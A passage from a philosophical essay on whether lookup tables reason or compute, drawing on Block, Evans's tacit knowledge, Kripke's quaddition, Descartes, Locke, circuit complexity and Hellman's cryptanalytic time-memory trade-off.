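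Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007), in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, explain further why the causes of a thought matter. They imagine a brain scientist inserting a probe into someone's brain and producing the thought that completes a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The person then announces the proof. This is either a fluke or a sign of the scientist's intelligence, because the thought didn't develop out of the person's own earlier thoughts. Similarly, they say that a state is the belief that if P then Q partly because it tends to combine with the belief that P to cause the belief that Q.

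In Block's tree, earlier events determine which branching point is active now, but not what the programmers wrote there. The instructions for Tuesday's replies already exist on Monday, whatever happens that day. The textbook compares this to a recipe for roast duck that ends by sending the cook to another page for the sauce. The duck recipe affects which recipe the cook reads next, but not what that recipe says. By contrast, even a sundial's condition on Monday is a major cause of its condition on Tuesday.

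McDermott answers that earlier states of the table do help produce later ones, and that the way they do so differs only in detail from the original program. The table never returns to an earlier state, but neither does any complicated program. The table would repeat a conversation word for word if someone reset it and typed the same remarks, but so would any physical system restored to exactly the same state. He also rejects the textbook's comparison with a person who can find square roots only by looking them up. He says the person corresponds to the search procedure, while the question is about the whole table.

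He is right that the ignorance of the person with the square roots shows nothing about a larger system. But his other answers miss the main objection, which is about how the entries are related. In the program that counts ones, the stored digit after two inputs helps to produce the stored digit after three, but the table's entries for "1, 1" and "1, 1, 0" have no effect on each other. One entry helped to produce the other only while the compiler was writing the table.

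It is harder to say whether a thinker needs such relations at the moment of answering. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think the ordinary idea of belief includes later beliefs developing from earlier ones. McDermott could reply that the ordinary idea was never meant for a machine whose every possible conversation someone had worked out in advance. But if the question is only whether the table computes its replies during the conversation, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson have the stronger argument.

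### Chess moves that nobody thought of

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson also describe a chess player who owns a table of best replies that grandmasters prepared over thousands of years. The player plays well without being good at chess, and the skill belongs to the grandmasters. The chess tables that exist today were not written by grandmasters.

An endgame table covers every position with a small number of pieces and records who wins if both sides play perfectly. ChessBase, in *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*, credits the first one to the computer scientist Ken Thompson. His table covered king and queen against king and rook, where the win can take more than thirty moves. The chess site Lichess explains that programs generate these tables backwards, starting from checkmates and other positions already known to be won. They need the seven-piece results to work out the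 eight-piece positions, because a capture turns an eight-piece position into a seven-piece one.

In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player who faces no matches has already lost. With one or two matches left, the player to move can take them all and win. With three, every move leaves the opponent one or two, so the player to move loses. With four or five, the player can leave three and win, and with six the player loses again. The table for 0 to 6 matches is therefore lose, win, win, lose, win, win, lose.

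If the table-maker wrongly marked three as a win, the error would spread, making four a loss and six a win. Once the table is complete, the entries no longer depend on one another, so somebody could change the entry for three without affecting the others.

Making the tables for chess takes a great deal of computing. The announcement *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that two machines, one with more than a terabyte of memory, needed five months to generate the tables for seven pieces. *Eight-piece tablebases*, an article on Chess.com, reports a win with seven pieces that takes 517 moves. The longest known win with six pieces takes 243.

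Nobody thought of those 517 moves before the program found them, so Block's remark about the clever colleague who wrote the pun doesn't apply. People worked out how to generate the table, and the program calculated the rest, with each result feeding into others. It seems better to say that making the table involved computation than that its makers did the thinking. The calculation is exhaustive and mechanical, and someone who doubts that a pocket calculator reasons will probably doubt that this program does.

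A player who looks up one move is retrieving it. But to print the whole winning line, a program has to find a good move, make it on the board, and repeat the process from the new position. The program computes the line because each step starts from the result of the last, even though it retrieves the information it needs about each position.

One can also go from a table to a method. Michie (1982) compares three ways for a computer to classify certain chess positions:

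| Method | Time (milliseconds) | Memory (thousands of words) |
|---|---|---|
| Searching through possible moves | 7.67 | 2.1 |
| Lookup table | 1.12 | 67.7 |
| Decision tree | 0.96 | 2.5 |

A program called ID3 made the decision tree, a branching series of tests, by sampling entries from the table. The tree was slightly faster than the table and used less than a twenty-fifth of the memory. It was also about 30 per cent more efficient than the best version Ross Quinlan, who wrote ID3, could program by hand. So how a method was made doesn't determine how it works. The lookup table only stores answers, although it took calculation to produce them. The decision tree was built from those stored answers but has to run tests to reach its own.

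### A table made by chance

The philosopher in Yudkowsky's essay also imagines someone reaching into a bin of all possible tables and, by pure luck, pulling out one that behaves exactly like a human being. Yudkowsky first replies that the improbability now comes from the philosopher, who chose to describe that table out of countless others. Asked what would follow if it really happened, he says the table wouldn't be conscious, because consciousness must involve more than inputs and outputs. Block likewise thinks that a machine produced by accident would be as unintelligent as one made by a team.

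McDermott points out that nearly all such tables would print gibberish, but a few would produce symphonies or settle famous conjectures. He doubts that most of those few tables would have mental states. He is more cautious about a table that can pass as a person for an hour. Although nobody optimised anything to make it, he asks how anyone could rule out that it is an extremely optimised version of a mind.

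The table for the game with matches has seven entries, each either "win" or "lose". Someone who filled it in by tossing a coin would get every entry right once in 128 attempts on average. That lucky table would be identical to one that someone worked out backwards, and a player would use it in the same way and get the same advice. So if looking up the answer in one table isn't reasoning, looking it up in the other isn't either.

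The difference in origin still matters in other ways. A player has reason to trust the calculated table, and whoever made it could correctly extend it to seven matches. The person with the coin would have only an even chance of getting seven right. It makes sense to say that only the calculated table expresses a calculation, since none went into the other.

Forming by chance wouldn't turn a machine's computation into retrieval either. If lightning struck a heap of parts and left behind a working adding machine, the machine would still carry the 1 when someone added 8 and 5, even though it had no designer and no history of calculation.

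## Telling a list of answers from a rule with the same answers

Two systems can give the same answer for every input they can take, like the two boxes for "exclusive or", even though one uses a list and the other a rule. In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans suggested that the difference lies in what causes the answers, and he described evidence that could reveal those causes without looking inside the systems. He was writing about language, but the test also works for sums.

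### A language with a hundred sentences

Evans imagined a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence is a predicate followed by a name, so the language has 100 sentences. If a stands for John, b for Harry, F for being bald and G for being happy, then Fa means that John is bald and Gb means that Harry is happy.

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out two complete descriptions of this language. One is a list of 100 axioms, or basic statements, each of which gives the meaning of one sentence, such as "Fa is true if and only if John is bald". The other has 21 axioms. Ten give the person each name stands for, ten give what each predicate requires of an object, and the last makes a sentence true if the object named meets the predicate's requirement. To get the meaning of Fa from the second description,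 one looks up a and F separately and combines the results. Both descriptions give the same meanings for all 100 sentences, so a speaker's understanding of whole sentences can't be evidence for one over the other.

Perhaps speakers don't know either set of axioms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares them to a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements fit complicated equations that the cyclist doesn't need to know. Evans agreed that speakers don't believe the axioms in the ordinary sense. Wright explains why with the example of a rat that avoids a food because the food once made it ill. A person who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it, warn the family or serve it to an enemy, while the rat can only avoid it. Whatever a speaker has in mind for the word F is equally limited, since it only helps the speaker understand sentences containing F. Evans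 called it tacit knowledge and treated it as a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances.

### Twenty states or a hundred

For Evans, having a disposition means having an underlying state that produces the responses. A speaker who fits the list has 100 of these states, one for each sentence, while a speaker who fits the other description has 20, one for each word. For the second speaker, understanding a sentence involves two of the 20 states, and each state is involved in understanding ten sentences. The state for a, for example, helps produce the responses to Fa, Ga, Ha and the seven other sentences that mention John.

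Evans expected a full account of the brain to settle which speaker has a list and which has one state per word. In the meantime, he looked at how people gain and lose the ability to understand sentences. Someone with one state per word who has learned Fb and Ga should understand Fa on first hearing it. Ten well-chosen sentences contain all twenty words, so a learner who could break them into words might understand the other ninety without further lessons, while a learner with a list would need a lesson for each.

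Losses should also come in groups. If an injury destroys the state for a, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John. If it also destroys the state for F, the speaker loses nineteen in total, because Fa belongs to both groups. A speaker with a list could lose Fa and keep every other sentence.

In 1987, Martin Davies added that how speakers revise their understanding is also evidence, according to the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020). Suppose a speaker learns that the sentence Fa is about Jack, not John. If the speaker uses a single state to understand the name a in ten sentences, they will take the other nine to be about Jack too. A speaker with a list will correct only Fa and still think that Ga is about John.

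Davies also used revision to tell two rules apart. One can drop the 21st axiom and build the combining into each predicate, so that the axiom for F says that F followed by a name is true if the object named is bald. The resulting twenty axioms give the same 100 meanings. But suppose everyone starts using these sentences about the past, so that Fa means that John was bald. A speaker with a single rule of combination could adjust with one change, while a speaker with the combining built into the predicates would have to make ten.

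### A list that fails like a rule

Davies saw that patterns of loss can be misleading. He imagined a speaker whose brain stores all 100 sentence meanings separately, in a memory with ten rows and ten columns. Each row holds the sentences for one name, and cells lose their contents without nutrients. If the supply to the first row fails, the speaker loses every sentence about John at once. This looks just like losing the word "a", which names John, even though the speaker only had a list of sentence meanings.

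According to Davies, the problem is that the nutrients aren't sensitive to the information in the cells, and would keep the cells alive just as well if they contained recipes. Revision is a better test here, because correcting one cell doesn't change its neighbours, regardless of how the cells are nourished.

A similar story can be invented about revision, a possibility the blog post raises. Suppose a small mechanism monitors the memory, and whenever somebody changes "John" to "Jack" in one cell, it makes the same change in the rest of the row. Revisions would then spread as they do for a speaker with one state per word. Yet the speaker with this memory still finds the complete meaning of Ga in a single search. Because the mechanism rewrote the row before the speaker heard the sentence, the spread of a revision can be evidence of precomputation rather than of how the speaker understands a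 sentence now.

Such examples make the evidence less certain, but they don't undermine Evans's basic idea. In both, one can still ask whether a state for a helps settle what the speaker takes Ga to mean, and the answer is no. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, restates the idea in terms of interventions and applies it to language models. If a system tacitly knows a rule, and doesn't merely behave as the rule describes, one can predict what will happen when a particular part inside it is changed.

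### One bad cell

Suppose two people add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. One looks up each sum in an answer table with 10,000 cells, one for each pair. The other has a step table with 100 cells, one for each pair of digits, and adds column by column, carrying where necessary.

Suppose someone changes the answer table's cell for 28 + 37 from 65 to 64. Its user now gets that sum wrong and the other 9,999 right. Suppose someone then changes the step table's cell for 8 and 7 from 15 to 14. Its user also gets 64 for 28 + 37, but now gets 104 instead of 105 for 48 + 57, and 143 instead of 153 for 81 + 72. The change affects the 100 sums with an 8 above a 7 in the ones column and the 100 with an 8 above a 7 in the tens column. One sum, 88 + 77, is in both groups, so the change makes 199 answers wrong.

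One can also damage the procedure and leave the table intact. A person who forgets to carry from the ones column will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and will get the wrong answer whenever the ones digits add up to ten or more.

| What someone damages | Wrong sums out of 10,000 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One cell of the answer table | 1 | 28 + 37 = 64 |
| One cell of the step table | 199 | 28 + 37 = 64, 81 + 72 = 143 |
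| The carry from the ones column | 4,500 | 19 + 19 = 28 |

The step table's errors are predictable in both number and size. An 8 above a 7 makes the answer 1 too small in the ones column and 10 too small in the tens column, so 88 + 77 comes out 11 too small. With ten-digit numbers, the same bad cell would make nearly one sum in ten wrong, much as five empty entries in the Pentium's table made many divisions wrong.

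A coffee stain could have a similar effect to Davies's nutrients. If the answer table is a book with a page for each first number, a stain on page 28 makes 100 sums illegible together. These sums are lost because they are stored on the same page, not because they share a step of addition. They include 28 + 30, which has no 8 above a 7, but not 48 + 57, which does.

A printer could produce a harder case by using the damaged step table to calculate a new answer table. The printed book would contain the same 199 wrong answers, so its user would make the same mistakes as the person with the step table. A repair would distinguish the two people, because correcting the one bad cell in the step table fixes all 199 of its user's answers, while correcting 28 + 37 in the book fixes only that answer. The pattern of errors in the book shows that a shared part was used to calculate those answers originally,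 and the effect of a repair shows whether a shared part is still used to produce them.

Damaging a part may also cause no errors. If a machine keeps three copies of the step table and uses the majority answer, one bad cell in one copy changes none of the sums, even though the machine still adds column by column. The absence of grouped errors is therefore weak evidence that a machine uses a list.

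### Wright's objections

Wright accepts that evidence about learning and loss would be significant, but asks why it should favour the 21 axioms. One could keep the list of 100 and add a claim about causes, for instance that a single brain state helps explain the speaker's competence with every sentence containing a. This would describe the causal structure without axioms about the meanings of words.

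This is a serious objection to Evans's account of what a theory of meaning is for. It weakens the distinction between a list and a rule less, because Wright concedes in his addition that the sentences have causes in common. But his wording is too loose to capture that distinction. It also fits the speaker with the nutrients, since a single supply line helps explain that speaker's competence with every sentence about John. A shared state has to help determine what the answers are, as the cell for 8 and 7 does, and not just keep them available.

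Wright also points out that Evans counts 20 states for 21 axioms. The axiom about combining names and predicates has no state of its own, because on Evans's definition anyone who tacitly knows the names and predicates already responds correctly to the sentences they form. But without that axiom, nobody could derive the meaning of any sentence from the other 20 axioms. Wright adds that Evans defines tacit knowledge of a name by how the speaker handles it alongside known predicates, and tacit knowledge of a predicate by how they handle it alongside known names, so neither definition helps someone who doesn't already understand the other.

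Both difficulties are milder for sums. An examiner can test the cell for 8 and 7 on its own by asking for 8 + 7, but can test a name in Evans's language only in a sentence. The person who says that 19 + 19 is 28 shows that the procedure for carrying can fail while every cell is sound, which is good reason to count the procedure as a separate part.

Wright proposes studying speakers as one might study homing pigeons. A theorist first designs a program that would get a bird home, then investigates how the bird's brain carries it out. Wright sees no reason why each axiom of the program should correspond to exactly one brain state. This view fits the machine with three copies of its table, so Evans's count of twenty states is better read as an example than as a requirement.

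The blog post argues that tacit knowledge isn't knowledge of any kind, because Evans's states have no connection with reasons or justification and speakers needn't have any idea of the axioms that describe those states. That may be right, but a calculator with a damaged cell makes the same grouped errors, and we can explain them without crediting it with knowledge.

### Addition and quaddition

Evans's two descriptions agree about every sentence in the language. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke considers two functions that disagree, but only about sums that a person has never done. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives his definition of "quaddition", which he writes as ⊕:

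x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" this person has always meant quaddition, which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so the answer that agrees with past use is 5. Kripke thinks the suggestion is crazy, but says that if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false.

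The past answers don't supply that fact. Even a person who had correctly added all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56 would have a record that fits quaddition as well as addition. Asking for 57 + 1 would distinguish the two, since addition gives 58 and quaddition gives 5. But if the person says 58, the sceptic can define another function that starts to differ from addition at 1,000, and then another that starts to differ at a million. Any finite record has a largest number, so further questions can rule out each rival but never all of them.

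More ordinary cases are common. Budding describes a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. It might be responding to pointed ears or to slitted pupils, and its answers so far may fit both. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would help show which feature it uses. A well-chosen test is enough when there are so few possible rules. An observer who has to guess among many can reasonably prefer the simplest rule that fits.

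Kripke's sceptic isn't asking what an observer should guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour. The question is what, among all those facts, makes it true that the person meant addition. The sceptic also wants the fact to justify the answer 125, and not just to predict it. (Kripke presents this as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he doesn't endorse it himself.)

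### Looking inside the adder

Evans's test seems to offer a solution. Suppose that damage and repair have shown that a person adds with a step table. For 68 + 57, they look up 8 and 7 in the table, write 5, carry 1, look up 6 and 5, and add the 1 to get 12. They have used both cells before, in 18 + 27 and 16 + 25. A person who quadds would also have to check whether either number is 57 or more, and this person's procedure includes no such check.

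This improves on the record of past answers because it gives a good reason to expect 125. An engineer who opened a quadding machine might find the extra check before it had ever affected an answer. A complete answer table for the numbers below 57 gives no reason to expect any particular answer to 68 + 57, because it has no entry for that sum. A person with only that table would have to stop, and it would be odd to say that they had been following either rule.

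If the procedure is a set of instructions in the person's mind, however, the sceptic can ask what the instructions mean. Kripke considers someone who explains addition as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic suggests that by "count" this person meant "quount", which differs from counting for large heaps. The sceptic can reinterpret "carry" and "next column" in the same way. Any further instruction on how to interpret these words would itself need interpreting, and so on without end.

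Another reply appeals to what the person would do, which doesn't depend on reading anything. On this view, to mean addition is to be disposed to give the sum of any two numbers. Kripke objects that people's dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are so long that nobody could live to hear them out. The sceptic can define a function that agrees with addition for all the numbers a person could manage and gives 5 for the rest, and everything the person would ever say fits both functions.

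Simon Blackburn replies that ordinary dispositions extend to situations that will never arise. A glass on Earth would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay on the way there. Likewise, a person's answer for an enormous sum is the one they would reach by repeating the procedure they already use. Levesque made a similar allowance for his pamphlet, which could handle a longer list without new sums. Paul Boghossian distinguishes the two cases because the glass could stay the same on Alpha Centauri, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. A person with such a brain could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean they have that ability now.

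Mistakes are another problem for the view that dispositions settle what people mean. Someone who always forgets to carry is disposed to say that 19 + 19 is 28. On this view, that person is correctly computing a function without carrying rather than adding badly. Jared Warren tries to avoid this problem by considering only what people do reliably in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed and nothing interferes with their thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article questions whether anyone can describe those conditions in a way that rules out every deviant function without mentioning that the person means addition.

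David Lewis looked for the difference in the functions themselves. Addition goes on in the same way when the numbers get large, unlike quaddition, so addition is the better candidate for what a person means unless something about them points to quaddition. This matches how people judge such cases. But Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both the properties that physics needs and mathematical functions, and people don't seem to discover what they mean by "plus" by comparing how simple the candidates are.

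The solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein gives up looking for a fact about the individual. Instead, other people are entitled to say that someone means addition if that person's answers agree with theirs in enough cases. This test can't distinguish a rule from a list, because someone who secretly read every answer from a large enough table would agree with other people as often as someone who added.

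The sceptic's question also applies to the step table in which 8 and 7 give 14. If its user means to add, 199 of the answers are mistakes, but if the user means a function that differs from addition wherever an 8 stands above a 7, those answers are all correct. Evans's test gives the same result in both cases, because the same cell is used in the same 199 sums. An engineer could therefore be certain that the user was computing and still be unable to tell a sceptic which function it was.

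## How many steps, and what decides them

Someone who adds with a step table takes many steps to reach an answer, whichever function a sceptic thinks they are computing, while someone with an answer table seems to take only one. A natural proposal is that a process counts as reasoning when it takes several steps. Philosophers discussed versions of this proposal long before there were computers.

### Descartes's chain

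Descartes, in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, allows only two ways of gaining certain knowledge, intuition and deduction. He defines intuition as a conception so clear and easy that it leaves no room for doubt, such as seeing that a triangle has just three sides. He defines deduction as drawing a necessary conclusion from other things known with certainty. Deduction takes time and relies on memory. Descartes compares it to inspecting a long chain. Nobody can take in all the links at a glance, but someone who has gone along the chain, and remembers that each link joined the next, knows that the last link connects to the first.

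For Descartes, each step of a deduction needs an intuition. To conclude that 2 plus 2 equals 3 plus 1, one has to see that both make 4 and that the conclusion follows. In *Descartes's Conception of Inference*, Gaukroger therefore reads Descartes as modelling deduction on intuition. Descartes adds that a conclusion one step from first principles can count as either an intuition or a deduction, depending on how one looks at it, so he doesn't give a number of steps at which deduction begins.

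Practice can also make many steps feel like one. Descartes supposes that he has learned how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. He can't yet see how A relates to E, so he runs through the relations repeatedly until he goes from first to last so quickly that he seems to see the whole at once. If A is twice B, B is three times C, C is twice D and D is five times E, then with practice he would see immediately that A is 60 times E. Someone who had only memorised the number 60 would answer just as fast. But if C turned out to be three times D, Descartes could run through the chain again and get 90, while the other person couldn't correct the 60. Descartes similarly says that people who remember every proof others have given are still not mathematicians unless they can solve new problems themselves.

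### Locke's intermediate ideas

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), draws a similar contrast but says more about what the steps are for. Sometimes the mind sees directly that two ideas agree or disagree, as when it sees that white is not black. When it can't, it has to find other ideas that connect the two, which Locke calls reasoning. For example, nobody can tell whether the three angles of a triangle equal two right angles just by comparing them. One has to find other angles that equal the triangle's three, and see that these also equal two right angles.

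In a later chapter, Locke gives a simpler example: the idea "animal" connects "man" with "living". "Dog" connected "puppy" with "animal" in the same way for the reader of the printed dictionary. Locke holds that an intermediate idea must have a visible connection with the ideas on both sides of it, and that the conclusion is unsupported if any connection is missing.

Locke also describes four degrees of reason: finding the intermediate ideas, arranging them in order, perceiving how they connect, and drawing the right conclusion. He ranks finding them highest. But since the others count too, a student who can follow someone else's proof about the triangle, but could never have discovered it, is also using reason.

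### Choosing the next step and knowing when to stop

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, take up Locke's idea of a search to say what tests of language models should measure. They define reasoning as a search for a connection between the concepts in a question and those in its answer, through a chain of intermediate concepts. In their notation, a search that starts from an input *x* goes through a series of states:

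s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁).

Each *f* is an operation chosen based on the state before it. A test, H(x, sₜ), returns 1 when the search has reached its goal, and *k* is the first step at which it does. Nwadike and colleagues say that in a search, both the choice of the next step and the stopping point must depend on intermediate results, and that having several steps is not what defines one.

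A mechanic with a car that won't start uses the result of each test to choose the next. If the headlights come on, the mechanic stops suspecting the battery and tests the fuel supply. If they don't, the mechanic tests the battery. The work ends when the mechanic finds the fault, which may take two tests or ten.

Nwadike and colleagues contrast reasoning with two other ways of getting the right answer. The first is memorisation, or reproducing a previously seen text almost word for word. This may be enough to recall that treating a lack of evidence as proof is called the appeal to ignorance. The second is what they call comprehension, which relies on learned associations and still works when the question is reworded. One test question says that Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and asks where he might go. The association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the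 right option. They think another question does require reasoning. It describes a study in which a special programme for young children improved their later success at school, and asks for the flaw in concluding that all children would benefit. The correct option is that many of the children had already received some other education without the investigators knowing.

The same question can belong to different categories for different people or models. Someone who has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason to solve a fourth, while someone who has seen 10,000 may solve the next one by comprehension, which Nwadike and colleagues compare to muscle memory.

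They also identify comprehension with Descartes's intuition, but this doesn't fit well. Descartes meant a grasp of the truth that leaves no room for doubt, while an association between words can easily mislead. He and Locke also thought every step of a proof needs an intuition, so for them intuition is part of reasoning and not just an alternative to it.

### The parity of twenty bits

The idea that several steps make the difference has trouble with lookup itself, because any table with yes-or-no answers can be written as a circuit with two layers. Xu (2021), in *Separating Circuits*, defines a circuit's size as its number of gates and its depth as the longest path from an input to the output. To turn a table into a circuit, one provides an AND gate for each input whose answer is 1. The gate checks whether the actual input is that one, bit by bit. A single OR gate then outputs 1 if any of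 the checks succeeds. (Reversing a bit before it enters a gate doesn't count as a layer.)

For the parity of three bits, the inputs with an odd number of ones are 100, 010, 001 and 111, so the circuit needs four AND gates. With 20 bits, half of the 1,048,576 possible inputs have an odd number of ones, so the circuit needs 524,288. No other choice of checks would reduce this number. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) explains that every check that can succeed must include every bit. If a check left one out, changing that bit would change the correct answer without changing the result of the check. *Circuit Depth Reductions* (2018) gives the same minimum for circuits in which OR gates feed a single AND gate.

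A lookup written this way has a second step that uses the results of the first. Two steps are therefore not enough for reasoning, because otherwise looking up an answer in a table would count as reasoning.

Nineteen exclusive-or gates in sequence can also compute the parity of 20 bits. The first gate combines two bits, and each later gate combines the result so far with one more bit. After seven bits, the result is the parity of those seven, which solves a smaller version of the problem. By contrast, an AND gate in the two-layer circuit only detects whether the input matches one particular entry. This difference in intermediate results, more than the number of steps, is why the sequence is better described as working out the answer.

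The number of sequential steps depends on how the gates are arranged. The same 19 gates can combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. The five rounds use 10, 5, 2, 1 and 1 gates, since a value without a partner waits for the next round. The total work is the same, but the longest chain of dependent steps falls from 19 to 5.

Other circuits fall between these and the table. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that the number of gates a parity circuit needs grows exponentially with the (*d* − 1)th root of *n*, where *d* is the fixed number of layers and *n* is the number of bits. Wesonga has proved this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The exponent grows in proportion to *n* with two layers, to its square root with three, and to its cube root with four. Each extra layer makes a much smaller circuit possible for large *n*, but there is no particular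 layer at which lookup turns into calculation.

### Column addition and the dictionary

If reasoning and lookup don't differ in the number of steps, perhaps they differ in what decides those steps. The user of Levesque's pamphlet makes the same 600 reads in the same order for every list of numbers. Nwadike and colleagues say that a procedure with a fixed number of steps cannot support search, so their definition of reasoning excludes column addition. Some readers will accept this, but the definition also excludes al-Khwarizmi's method for finding his unknown number and a student following someone else's proof line by line.

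It is also unclear when a procedure chooses its next step. Someone who adds in columns will look up different digits depending on what they carried. One can describe this as repeating a single operation, "look up the current digits", or as choosing among a hundred operations, such as "look up 8 and 7". The same is true of any procedure. If *c(s)* is the operation it selects in state *s*, one can define a single operation *F* as "carry out *c(s)* in the current state *s*". Repeating *F* produces the same states without any further choice. The table of a Turing machine is an operation of this kind.

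The stopping point may seem to depend less on the description. Euclid's method for finding the highest common factor of two numbers divides the larger by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and repeats this until the remainder is 0. The last divisor is the answer. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the method gives 6 after three divisions. For 55 and 34, it gives 1 after eight divisions.

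But nine divisions are always enough for two different numbers below 100. Someone could write instructions with exactly nine rounds, where any rounds after the answer appears leave it unchanged. For these numbers, the instructions lead to the same divisions and answers as the original method, so it would be strange to say that only someone using the original method reasons. The fixed version is less general, since larger numbers may need more rounds.

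The definition also seems too broad. When a reader looks up "puppy" in a dictionary, each comparison determines which way to turn next and whether to stop. The same is true when a computer searches a sorted list of a million entries by repeatedly halving it, which may take anywhere from one comparison to twenty. Both fit the notation, and Nwadike and colleagues themselves give looking up a file on a computer as an example of search.

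They could answer that the words a reader passes on the way are not intermediate concepts connecting "puppy" to its definition. This is a good answer, but it relies on Locke's requirement that the intermediate ideas connect the question to the answer. Whether each step depends on the last is a separate matter, as these four procedures show:

| Procedure | Answer built from intermediate results | Stopping point depends on intermediate results |
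|---|---|---|
| Comparing a question with every entry in a list and taking the closest | No | No |
| Searching a dictionary | No | Yes |
| Adding in columns | Yes | No |
| Euclid's method | Yes | Yes |

Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *What is AI reasoning?*, put less weight on choice and define reasoning as the exact application of rules in one or more steps. Whether the reasoning is valid depends only on applying the rules exactly, not on how the reasoner selected them, and even a random selection may be reasonable. They say that selecting the rules may involve intelligence and creativity.

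Column addition easily meets this definition. But the definition requires only one step and allows any function as a rule, so "give the answer printed next to the question" seems to count as a rule too. Lawrence and Maasch expect a reasoner to have some justification for its choice of rules, but someone using an answer table could say that the table is reliable.

Locke's distinction between finding a proof and following one is more helpful here. The mechanic has to find a method, while someone adding in columns already has one. Choosing steps based on earlier results is a good sign that someone is solving a problem they don't yet know how to solve. But people can also work out an answer without choosing steps this way, as they do when they follow a method learned at school.

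### Between 2.34 and 2.35

In the examples so far, the table held either the answer or only small parts of it. Before pocket calculators, people often used tables that held values close to the answer. Suppose someone needs the logarithm of 2.345 from a table that gives 0.369216 for 2.34 and 0.371068 for 2.35. Because 2.345 is halfway between 2.34 and 2.35, they add half the difference between the two logarithms (0.000926) to the first one and get 0.370142. This method is called interpolation. The correct value to six places is 0.370143.

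The user retrieves two numbers and computes a third that the table doesn't contain. Both retrieved numbers are intermediate results, because a misprint in either would change the answer. But if the user wanted the logarithm of 2.34, they would read it from the table.

The closer together the table's entries are, the less work is left for the user. A table with an entry for every thousandth would contain 2.345 itself. If the table had entries only for 2 and 3, drawing a straight line between them would give about 0.3618, which is wrong in the second decimal place, so the user would need a better method. With no table, the user would have to calculate the logarithm from scratch.

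Even a single answer can be hard to classify. Someone who finds 0.370143 in a finer table and writes down 0.3701 has changed the entry, but most people would still call this retrieval, presumably because rounding adds so little.

### The most similar flat

An estate agent valuing a flat might look for the most similar one in a file of past sales. Suppose the closest match is 70 square metres and sold for £210,000, and the new flat is 74 square metres. The agent could repeat the £210,000, or work out that the old flat sold for £3,000 per square metre and value the new one at £222,000.

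Repeating the old price is retrieval, but the agent can do it for any flat, including flats nobody considered when compiling the file. In Levesque's examples, generality always came with composition, while here it comes from matching questions to entries more loosely. Looser matching reduces accuracy, because the price will be badly wrong if even the closest flat is very different. It resembles what Nwadike and colleagues call comprehension, which also handles new wordings of familiar questions.

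The second valuation adapts an old answer to a new question with a short computation, and its result depends on the old price. Choosing the most similar flat may take even more work, since the agent may have to weigh size against location and the state of the kitchen. If so, most of the thought goes into finding the entry, even when the agent then copies the price unchanged.

### Hellman's chains

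In cryptography, an attacker looking for a secret key can choose almost exactly how much to store and how much to work out. Trying all *N* possible keys takes *N* operations and hardly any storage. The attacker can instead encrypt a fixed message under every key beforehand and store the *N* results in sorted order, each with its key. When someone later encrypts that message with the secret key, the attacker looks up the result in the table and reads off the key. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, notes that searching the table takes up to log₂ *N* comparisons, but he counts the search as one operation.

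His own method lies between these two. It uses an operation *f* that encrypts the fixed message under a key and shortens the result so that it can serve as another key. Suppose *f* takes 7 to 2, 2 to 9, 9 to 4 and 4 to 11. The attacker computes this chain in advance but stores only its two ends, 7 and 11.

Later, the attacker learns that *f* takes somebody's secret key to 9. Since 9 is not a stored end, the attacker applies *f* to it and gets 4, then applies *f* again and gets 11, which is a stored end. The attacker then goes back to the start of that chain, 7. Applying *f* to 7 gives 2, and applying it to 2 gives 9, so the key is 2. The table didn't contain this key, so the attacker had to calculate it from the stored starting point.

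Chains sometimes run into each other, so the attacker needs several tables with slightly different versions of *f*. Leaving aside constant factors and the work of making the tables, chains of *t* steps require about *N*/*t* stored entries and *t*² operations. For a million keys this gives:

| Steps in each chain | Stored entries | Operations to find a key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 100 |
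| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The first row is plain lookup, and the last is no faster than trying every key. Hellman estimated that his method would cut the cost of finding a key for the Data Encryption Standard, then the official American cipher, from about $5,000 to about $10. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul (2026), in *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime*, note that attackers have widely used a variation of Hellman's method, called a rainbow table, to crack passwords.

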